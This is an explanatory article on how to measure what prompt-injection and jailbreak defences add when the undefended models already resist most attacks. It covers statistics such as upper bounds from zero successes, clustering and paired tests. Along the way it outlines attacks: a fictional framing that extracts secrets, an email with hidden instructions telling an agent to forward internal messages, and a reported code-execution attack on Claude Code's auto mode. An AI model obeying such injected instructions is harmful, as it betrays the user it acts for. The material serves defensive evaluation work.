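# How to measure what a defence adds when the undefended AI model already resists most attacks

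## What does a defence add, and why does a near-zero baseline hide it?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Companies use these models as chat assistants and, increasingly, as agents that read files, browse the web and send messages on a user's behalf. Some people try to make the models misbehave by writing text that exploits how they follow instructions. Developers train their models to resist such attacks, and many also add other protections, such as a standing instruction or a filter on incoming text.

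Comparing success rates for the same attacks with and without a defence works well for measuring what the defence adds when a large share of the attacks succeed against the undefended model. But the strongest models of 2026 resist most standard test attacks unaided, so both rates are often at or near zero, and the comparison can no longer distinguish a useful defence from a useless one.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

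A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Suppose a museum's chat assistant for a children's treasure hunt is told to keep the answers secret. A visitor asks for a bedtime story in which a guard reads the answer sheet aloud, and the assistant writes the story with the answers in it. This example is harmless, but people use the same kind of fictional framing to ask for malware. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) sort the attacks they collected into five categories, including role-play, direct demands to ignore earlier rules, and long texts that escalate step by step.

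A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, email or file, and meant to make the model act against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives an example in the September 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model). An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user then asks an agent to summarise the inbox. If the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

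In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in an injection the user is the victim and may never see the offending text. This affects where a defence has to be placed, because a filter on what users type can catch the museum visitor's attack but not the one in the email.

### Where defences act

A defence here means any layer added to a model to stop attacks. The main kinds act at different points between the user's request and the agent's action.

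| Defence | Where it acts | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions from the developer | In the text the model reads before the conversation starts | Directs the model to treat instructions inside emails as mere content |
| Input filter | On the user's message, before the model receives it | Finds nothing, because the request for a summary is innocent |
| Probe on tool results | On material the agent fetches, before the model acts on it | Flags the email as containing an instruction |
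| Output classifier | On the model's reply, before the user receives it | Probably finds nothing, because the harm lies in an action and the summary may look normal |
| Fixed rule on actions | On the step the agent is about to take | Blocks forwarding to outside addresses, whatever the model has concluded |

Developers combine these defences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes some products that pair probes on incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. A test of one layer may therefore leave others running. "Undefended model" here means the model with its own training but without the layer under test. The baseline is that model's attack success rate on a given test.

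Most of the recent change has come from training. Jaiswal and colleagues separate training-based defences, which alter the model itself, from inference-time defences, which operate outside it and leave its parameters unchanged. In this terminology, only the second kind counts as a defence. Resistance from training belongs to the baseline, and it can be large. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack model that OpenAI built to generate prompt injections and then used in training its own products. An early version discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The same class succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on attacks from the finished attack model. A filter that stopped this class of attack would have prevented many successful attacks on GPT-5.1, but it would prevent far fewer on GPT-5.6 Sol because the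 model already resists most of them.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so it depends on what the tester counts as a success and which attacks the tester includes. Jaiswal and colleagues count as a success any reply that meaningfully complies with the attack's aim, including a refusal followed by partial help, and treat silence as a failed attack. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided the successes by the number of injections the model had viewed, because an agent that never opens the web page carrying an injection has not resisted it. Counting unseen injections as failed attacks would push the rate toward zero without making the model any safer.

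A scenario is a test situation with a task, an attacker's goal and a place for the attack. Testers usually attack each scenario many times, so they can report either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 40 coding scenarios and allowed 200 attempts on each, or 8,000 in all. Without additional safeguards, and with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts), 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45. These successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the rate per scenario was 32.5%.

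Both numbers are correct. The per-attempt rate reflects the average odds for an attacker with one attempt, and the per-scenario rate is closer to the odds for an attacker with 200 attempts at one target. Comparing a per-attempt rate with a per-scenario rate is meaningless, so every rate needs a stated unit.

### Three measures of a defence's value

If *b* is the baseline attack success rate and *d* is the rate with the defence on, the **absolute difference** is *b* − *d*, in percentage points. The **relative reduction** is (*b* − *d*) / *b*, the share of successes that disappears. The **catch rate on residual attacks** is measured only on the few attacks that still beat the undefended model, and is the share of them that the defence stops.

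| Baseline | With defence | Absolute difference | Relative reduction | Successes prevented per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15 points | 75% | 1,500 |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.15 points | 75% | 15 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 points observed | 0 divided by 0 | none observed |

The first two rows could come from the same filter. In both, it blocks three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but the absolute reduction is a hundred times smaller for the more resistant model. Deciding whether the filter is worth its running costs requires the absolute figure, plus an estimate of how many attacks will arrive and how much harm a successful one would do. The relative figure is more useful for comparing two filters tested on different models.

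The catch rate often equals the relative reduction, but not always. The second row has 20 residual attacks in 10,000 attempts. Suppose the defence stops 17 of the 20, but 2 attacks that the model had resisted on its own now succeed. Five attacks then succeed in total, so the catch rate is 85% but the relative reduction is 75%. These new successes can occur because the added layer changes how the model reads its task, or because a model's replies vary from run to run.

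That variation can distort the catch rate in particular. An attack that works three times in ten will fail on seven replays out of ten even if the defence does nothing. Testers who collect attacks that succeeded once and replay them only with the defence on will credit the defence with those failures. They also need to replay the same attacks with the defence off.

A more common mistake is to report how many attacks from a public list a filter flags. If the filter flags 99% of the list but the model would have refused every item anyway, the filter has added nothing on that list. Its value lies in stopping the attacks the model wouldn't refuse, which may look quite different from the rest.

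In the third row of the table there are no residual attacks to catch, so the relative reduction and the catch rate are both undefined. Subtraction gives zero, but that is only the difference in this sample, and it doesn't establish what the defence truly contributes. Suppose the true success rates were 0.2% without the defence and 0.05% with it, and each attempt succeeded independently at those rates. A test of 100 attempts on each side would show no successes on either side more than three-quarters of the time. Statisticians call this a floor effect, where both scores are so close to the lowest possible value that the difference between them doesn't show.

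### How common near-zero baselines have become

The clearest case is in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model was attacked in coding environments by Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that uses automated search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its prompt injections. Anthropic reported the success rate of a single attempt and the share of attack goals for which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. Both were 0.0%, with and without extended thinking, and with and without safeguards on the material the model's tools returned.

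Two older models went through the same test. The figures below are for standard thinking and 200 attempts per goal.

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Absolute difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 25.0% | 62.5 points | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10 points | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points observed | undefined |

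The safeguards clearly stopped some attacks on Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 4.6, the bottom row is consistent with safeguards that can stop most of what gets past the model, but also with safeguards that stop none of it. VentureBeat, reporting on the card, summed up the coding result as "no safeguards needed", which is a stronger claim than two zeros can support. The article also compared what developers disclose, and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 gave no comparison of results with safeguards on and off.

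Near-zero baselines have most affected tests that use static attacks, which come from a fixed list written without regard to the system being tested. Anthropic long reported results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Its attacks came from a contest in which thousands of people refined their methods against the models then available, and Gray Swan kept those that had worked on several models. The benchmark then ran these attacks unchanged on newer models, which developers had continued to improve. In June 2026, in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it would stop using the benchmark as its main comparison with other developers' models because Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

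Anthropic finished retiring the older benchmark in July, in the Opus 5 card. It wrote there that its models had saturated most public prompt-injection benchmarks, meaning that scores were too close to the limit to tell models apart, and that the same was true of tests by outside research organisations. The replacement, also from Gray Swan and its partners, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the builders chose because they carried over well from one model to another. Opus 5's baseline was near zero on this benchmark too, with an attacker who had one attempt succeeding 0.2% of the time. The low baseline in the worked example above is therefore not unusual.

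In the same month, OpenAI wrote that its latest models had also saturated commonly used robustness evaluations. They scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks for injections in developer tools and browsing. These scores measure resistance, so 97% corresponds to an attack success rate of 3%. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April, had covered prompt injection in a single section on known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and outside applications.

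A near-zero baseline can also hide what a system prompt adds. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 300 election-related requests that violate its usage policy, once without a system prompt and once on its consumer chat service with the default one. The model gave a harmless response to every request in both settings. This is unsurprising because the harmful requests were straightforward, but it leaves the system prompt's contribution unmeasured. In a harder set of 120 conversations, where a simulated user escalated gradually, the model responded appropriately 91% of the time in both settings. This second result is much more informative because the model alone failed about 9% of the time, which left room for the system prompt to help. Any improvement was too small to detect, given margins of error of four and five points.

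This does not hold for every model. On the replacement benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, about fifteen times the rate for Opus 5. Jaiswal and colleagues studied ten open models small enough to run on a university's own hardware, and found that long, reasoning-heavy attacks consistently got past the lightweight defences they tried. Anyone protecting a model of that size still has plenty of successful attacks to measure a defence against.

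### What a double zero can mean

The model may be enough on its own. Its training would then have closed every route open to the attackers in question, and the defence layer would add only delay, cost and false positives (harmless inputs or actions that it blocks). The Opus 4.6 coding result gives this explanation some support, since Shade was not a weak attacker in general and reached 87.5% of its goals against Sonnet 4.5. If the model is enough, the score should not change with longer tests and better attackers.

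A baseline may also be near zero because the attacks are too weak. In the first version of Shade's computer-use test, in which the model operates a graphical interface, attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 0% of the time. Anthropic and Gray Swan then found a stronger version of the attacker, which succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of single attempts and on 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. It also revealed a gap between results with safeguards on and off. A test of plain requests can also be too easy. On questions touching on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's system prompt raised the harmless-response rate on single messages only from 99.3% to 100%, but raised the rate of appropriate responses in long conversations from 60% to 94%.

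The baseline can also be near zero because the test is too small. An attack with a 1 in 500 chance of success will usually fail in all of 100 attempts. Sent to a million inboxes, it would still succeed about 2,000 times, and a defence that stopped three-quarters of those successes would prevent about 1,500. Running the same attacks more times would eventually reveal such a success.

Both explanations predict near-zero attack success with and without the defence, but they call for different decisions. A developer who believes the model suffices might remove the defence to save the expense. If the attacks were just weak, removing it could expose users to the first competent attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers who revise their methods against a particular defence do get through.

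A baseline describes a model together with a set of attacks, not the model alone. OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public prompt-injection contest and compared two sources of attacks on GPT-5.1. Human contestants had found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios, and OpenAI's trained attack model found one in 84%. The model and scenarios were the same, but the two baselines would lead to very different conclusions about how much is left for a defence to do.

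The rest of the system around the model also affects the baseline. In July, Anthropic reported a success rate of 0.56% per attempt against Opus 5. In September, the rate on the same 40 coding scenarios was 2.68%, in a test that now included the production system's routing of some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which served 57% of the requests that received a valid response. When Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the rate reached 90.93%, with at least one success in every scenario. Anthropic considers this attacker far better equipped than a real one, because it practises on the same scenarios it is tested on. All three figures are labelled "Opus 5, with thinking, without probes", and a reader who has only that label cannot tell whether a probe would have 45 successful attempts to stop or more than 7,000.

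## What does a score of zero in several hundred attempts prove?

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for users on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By default, the agent had previously asked users to approve actions one at a time. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Probes also scan tool outputs for hidden instructions. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gave several reasons to trust this arrangement, including a prompt-injection test in which every attack failed.

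### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data, financial fraud or credential phishing. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have tuned auto mode to them. The attacks were transferred, meaning their makers developed them against one system (here the older Claude Opus 4.7) and then ran them unchanged on others.

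No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This result alone would be no evidence that auto mode helped, since the models might have resisted every attack without it. Trajectory Labs also ran the Claude models in a mode that bypasses permission checks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same scenarios in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once with full access and once with Codex's automatic reviewer. The rates below are per attempt.

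| System | Without automatic checks | With automatic checks | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code (average) | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 points |

The 0.09% success rate without auto mode matters more than the zero with it. If each of the three Claude models faced 720 attempts, 0.09% is 2 successes in 2,160, so the models resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks unaided and left auto mode about two to stop. Anthropic said it included the comparison "to illustrate the power of this defense-in-depth approach", but the difference between two successes and none is too small to show much. Even if auto mode did nothing, both successes would fall on the same side of the comparison half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

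The Codex figures are much easier to interpret. They correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts without the reviewer and 42 with it, a relative reduction of 69%. They also rule out the possibility that the attacks failed on Claude because they were too weak to work on any current model. Codex thus serves as a positive control, a condition where the test should find something, included to check that it can.

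The table is a poor guide to which company has the better defence. GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer on did worse than the Claude models with no added defence, so in a ranking by final score, auto mode would get credit for resistance that comes from the Claude models' training. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its highest reasoning effort, "max", while the Claude models ran at "high". Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published.

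### How high the true rate could still be

Even for the whole system, model and auto mode together, zero successes in 720 attempts only sets an upper limit on the true success rate, which could still be above zero.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean sheet becomes. The usual convention is to look for the value of *p* at which a clean sheet would happen only 5% of the time, and to treat anything higher as implausible:

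(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 attempts this comes to 0.415%, or about 1 in 240. There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

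| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 72 | 4.08% | 4.17% |
| 720 | 0.415% | 0.417% |

Surgeons had the same problem as AI developers when they claimed zero deaths or complications in a series of operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) responded to such claims by recommending the rule for any series of more than 30 patients, which is about where the two columns start to agree.

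The bound of 0.415% is the highest true success rate that the result leaves reasonably open. Lower rates fit the data better, so 0.415% is not the best estimate of the true rate. If the attempts were independent, the bound is low enough for a developer who could tolerate one success in a hundred attempts of this kind, but it doesn't settle the question for one who expects a million such attempts a year, because it still allows about 4,000 successes.

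The upper bound is also the wrong number to use in a comparison. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare interventions may mix methods, setting a deliberately pessimistic figure beside an ordinary estimate. In the Claude result, the upper bound for any one of the three models with auto mode on is 0.415%, while the average observed rate with it off is 0.09%. Someone comparing the two would conclude that auto mode might have more than quadrupled the risk, but the apparent increase comes from comparing an upper bound with an observed rate.

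### Ten attempts on one scenario

The calculation so far treats the 720 attempts as independent, but they were probably what statisticians call clustered. A model that detects the trick in one run of a scenario will tend to detect it in the other nine, so the repeat runs add less information than the first.

In the extreme case, each attack scenario either succeeds on every run or fails on every run. Ten runs of a scenario then give no more information than one, so the test has 72 independent observations instead of 720. The same results now give an upper bound on the attack success rate of about 4.1%, ten times higher.

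Runs of the same scenario are usually partly correlated. The standard measure of this is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all runs of a scenario turn out the same. With *m* runs per scenario, *n* attempts carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Putting that effective number into the formula for the bound gives only a rough estimate.

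| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Effective number of attempts | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A test with no successes can't show which row applies, because when every run of every scenario fails, the results have no variation to estimate ρ from. The Codex runs on the same scenarios could give some indication of ρ, but the correlation may differ between models, and Anthropic's post doesn't give results for each scenario.

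Other tests suggest that the effect can be strong. In the Opus 5 coding test described earlier, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had a success, so a few scenarios were evidently much easier to attack than the rest.

Ignoring clustering is a common mistake in evaluations of language models. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that take it into account (a standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if the test were repeated with a new sample). According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, the corrected standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. That is close to the maximum ratio for ten runs per scenario, which is the square root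 of ten, or about 3.2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing from the same year, which found that reported standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

Even under the harshest correction, the Codex reviewer appears to stop some attacks. With 720 independent attempts on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 10 to 16.5 percentage points. With only 72 on each side, it widens to roughly 3 to 24 points, which still excludes zero.

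Clustering also limits what a tester can gain by repeating runs. However many times Trajectory Labs repeated its 72 scenarios, the effective number of attempts could not exceed 72/ρ, which is 144 if ρ is 0.5. Writing new scenarios takes more work than rerunning old ones, but past a certain point it is the only way to tighten the bound.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described a public challenge held that year, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people took part, and all 6,000 attempts failed. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. But every attempt had the same target, goal and way in, and many participants may have tried similar ideas, so the bound applies at best to the chance that another similar email to the same assistant would succeed.

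It is also unclear whether the model or its system prompt protected the secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a system prompt that told it not to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email, and Willison doesn't mention a run without those rules. Opus 4.6 scored zero in Anthropic's coding test even with its safeguards off, so the prompt may have added little or no protection.

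### How many attempts a comparison needs

Bounding one rate is easier than showing that two rates differ. To show a difference, a tester needs a large enough sample in each arm (each side of the comparison) to make a real effect likely to show. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

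With *b* for the baseline and *d* for the rate with the defence on, the usual approximation for the number of independent attempts per arm is

*n* = 7.85 × [*b*(1 − *b*) + *d*(1 − *d*)] / (*b* − *d*)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two arms, and the denominator is the effect squared. If a defence cuts successes from 20% to 10%, the bracketed terms add up to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the denominator is 0.01, so *n* is 7.85 × 25, or about 200.

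| Baseline | With defence | Independent attempts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | about 9,400 |
| 0.09% | 0.045% | about 52,000 |

The defence halves the success rate in every row. But detecting that reduction takes about 260 times as many attempts on a model with the baseline that Trajectory Labs measured for Claude as on a model where a fifth of attempts succeed without the defence.

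When success rates are low, the factors 1 − *b* and 1 − *d* are almost 1, so for a defence that halves the rate, *n* is about 47/*b*. The tester therefore needs about 47 successes in the undefended arm, however many attempts that takes. Trajectory Labs had 137 successes for Codex without the reviewer but only about 2 for Claude without auto mode.

A stronger defence is easier to detect, but even a perfect one would take more attempts to detect than the Claude comparison included. If auto mode stopped every attack, the tester would need at least six successful attacks with it off and none with it on, because six successes would all fall on the same side by luck about 3% of the time, and five about 6% of the time. At a baseline of 0.09%, an 80% chance of seeing six successes takes roughly 8,800 attempts per arm, about four times as many as the three Claude models faced together. All these figures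 assume that attempts are independent, so clustering raises them unless the design compensates for it.

Failing to find a difference in a test that was too small is not evidence that the defence is useless. Showing that a defence adds nothing worth having requires an equivalence test. The tester decides in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 0.1 points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines such tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For a defence, a null test would mean running the undefended model twice to see how much the score moves when nothing has changed.

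### Running the same attacks in both arms

Some of the noise in a comparison arises because the attacks each arm receives differ by chance. If the undefended arm happens to get more of the strong ones, the defence will look better than it is. Running the same attacks in both arms removes this error and requires nothing extra. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2025 work by Wang, which showed that such paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

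To take an invented example, suppose a tester runs 400 different attacks once with a defence off and once with it on.

| | Succeeds with defence on | Fails with defence on |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with defence off** | 20 | 16 |
| **Fails with defence off** | 4 | 360 |

Attacks succeed 9% of the time with the defence off (36 of 400) and 6% of the time with it on (24 of 400). If these rates came from two separate sets of 400 attacks, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 11% of the time, and most testers would call the result inconclusive.

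McNemar's test uses only the pairs that differ, so it ignores the 20 attacks that worked both times and the 360 that failed both times. Of the remaining 20 attacks, 16 worked only with the defence off and 4 only with it on. If the defence made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 16 to 4 or more uneven would happen only about 1.2% of the time. Analysed this way, the same 800 runs that looked inconclusive give fairly good evidence that the defence works.

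With larger samples, a shortcut is to divide the square of the difference between the two counts by their sum. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here the result is (16 − 4)² / (16 + 4) = 7.2, but with so few differing pairs, the exact coin-toss calculation is safer.

The 4 attacks that worked only with the defence on may reflect chance or openings that the defence created. Anthropic has published real results in this form. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the auto mode classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of attacks, its rate across all of Apollo's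 attacks, then about 60 in every 1,000 would be newly caught and about 18 newly missed. Reporting only the overall miss rate, which fell from 12% to 7%, would have hidden the newly missed attacks.

When each scenario has ten runs, individual runs can't be meaningfully paired, because the third run with the defence off has no special connection with the third run with it on. The tester can instead compare whole scenarios by taking the share of successes in each scenario with the defence off, subtracting the share with it on, and treating the 72 differences as the data. This also deals with the clustering, because each scenario counts once.

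But pairing can't make up for a lack of successful attacks. In the Claude test, almost every pair would be two failed attacks, which McNemar's test ignores. At most two pairs would differ, and even if both favoured the defence, that could easily happen by chance.

### Attacks outside the sample

This arithmetic applies only to attacks like those in the test. More runs reduce the uncertainty about those attacks, and more scenarios of the same kind reduce it further, but neither provides evidence about methods the test makers did not think of or chose to leave out.

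Within three weeks of auto mode becoming the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The attack was not among the 72 scenarios. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that its three variants, run five times each, succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gave the counts as three, three and four successes.

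These samples are tiny. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The samples are still enough to show that this attack does not belong to the population that Trajectory Labs sampled. If its true success rate were 0.415%, the probability of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

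The two results are consistent because one is a low success rate averaged over a particular collection of attacks, and the other is a high success rate for a single attack outside that collection. Even if the 72 scenarios had been drawn at random from everything attackers do, a type of attack that made up 1% of the total would have had an almost 50% chance of being left out. If that type worked 60% of the time and everything else failed, the overall success rate would be 0.6%, which is above the bound. Attackers also use an attack more often once they learn that it works.

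There is some dispute about whether Rehberger's attack counts as prompt injection. In an update to a post from late August, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that it does not fit the classic definition, because the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. Instead, the attacker misleads the model by arranging the material it works with. On this view, the attack was outside the scope of a prompt-injection test, and the score of zero is still valid as a result about prompt injection. That is a fair defence of the test, but a user attacked this way still loses control of the machine.

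According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and was "not a security guarantee". Rehberger thought this was hard to reconcile with the publicity given to the score of zero. Crosley found the reply honest but objected to marketing the score as a property of the product. The objection is sound, since the score depends on both the product and the attacks used to test it.

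Rehberger's reported runs do not show what auto mode adds, because all of them had it switched on. They do show that a defence can also do harm. In a few of them, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Willison (2026) had asked for more independent confirmation as soon as Anthropic published its figures. In that earlier post, he also described another possible attack, through a malicious software package, and could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it. Running the 72 scenarios another thousand times would not show whether he was right.

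## Does a difference appear when the attacker gets many attempts?

An attacker who fails can try again, so a defence that barely changes the odds of success in one attempt may greatly change the odds over many. Testers can therefore report success within *k* attempts, which is the share of scenarios where at least one of *k* attacks succeeds. This is the easiest way to raise a near-zero score because it needs no new scenarios. Testers who already attack each scenario 100 or 200 times can calculate it from their existing results.

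### From one attempt to many

As in the calculation of upper bounds, *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k* if each succeeds with probability *p*. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *k* × *p* is small, this is close to *k* × *p*, so an attacker with ten attempts succeeds almost ten times as often as an attacker with one. The curve flattens as *k* grows, because it can't go above 100%. The table applies the formula to a filter that cuts the success rate per attempt from 0.2% to 0.05%.

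| Attempts | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.15 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 18.1% | 4.9% | 13.3 points |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 39.4% | 47.1 points |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

The filter is the same in every row. After 10,000 attempts, at least one attack almost always succeeds against both systems, and this ceiling effect makes the filter's benefit nearly as hard to detect as the floor effect did. For small per-attempt success rates *b* without the defence and *d* with it, the gap between the systems' chances of being breached is widest after about ln(*b*/*d*) / (*b* − *d*) attempts, which is about 920 here.

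A gap of 47 points between series of 1,000 attempts is not much stronger evidence than a gap of 0.15 points between single attempts. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the larger gap takes about 13 series on each side, or 13,000 attempts, while detecting the smaller one takes about 8,700 attempts on each side. Longer series show what a persistent attacker can achieve, but a tester needs more attempts to strengthen the evidence.

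### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results for Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's older benchmark, and the formula for independent attempts matches them well at ten attempts but badly at 100.

| Attempts | Reported success | Predicted if attempts are independent | Predicted if 37% of scenarios are immune |
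|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The independent prediction fails because it assumes that attempts have the same 4.7% chance of success in every scenario. When scenarios differ, attacks succeed early in the easy ones, and most later attempts are in scenarios where attacks seldom or never work. The last column shows the prediction if no attack works in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. This reproduces all three figures, but other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit them equally well.

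A single-attempt rate therefore isn't enough to calculate the rate for 100 attempts, so evaluators have to run all 100. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's success, because an attacker who learns from failures may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

The Opus 4.5 figures are more reliable for showing how attack success changes with the number of attempts than for showing how vulnerable the model is. In February 2026, after working with Gray Swan to correct grading errors in the benchmark, Anthropic put the rate of successful attacks on the model within 100 attempts at only 16.5%. The February figure also covers only injections hidden in outside data, not attacks by malicious users.

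### The Gray Swan competition and its benchmark

The same unevenness appears when people write the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts at prompt injection, not counting duplicates, against agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger, which is more than most real attackers would know. The organisers asked for vendors' filters to be off, so the results are baselines.

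Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so about 60 succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random across the scenarios, about 30 of the 37 would have had at least one. The gap between 30 and 13 may partly reflect which scenarios participants focused on, but it is large enough to suggest that many scenarios were much harder than others.

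Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition ended, and participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. They would probably have found more in a longer competition.

Gray Swan then built a benchmark by sampling up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. For the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, it ran a later version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reported these rates, all with extended thinking:

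| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

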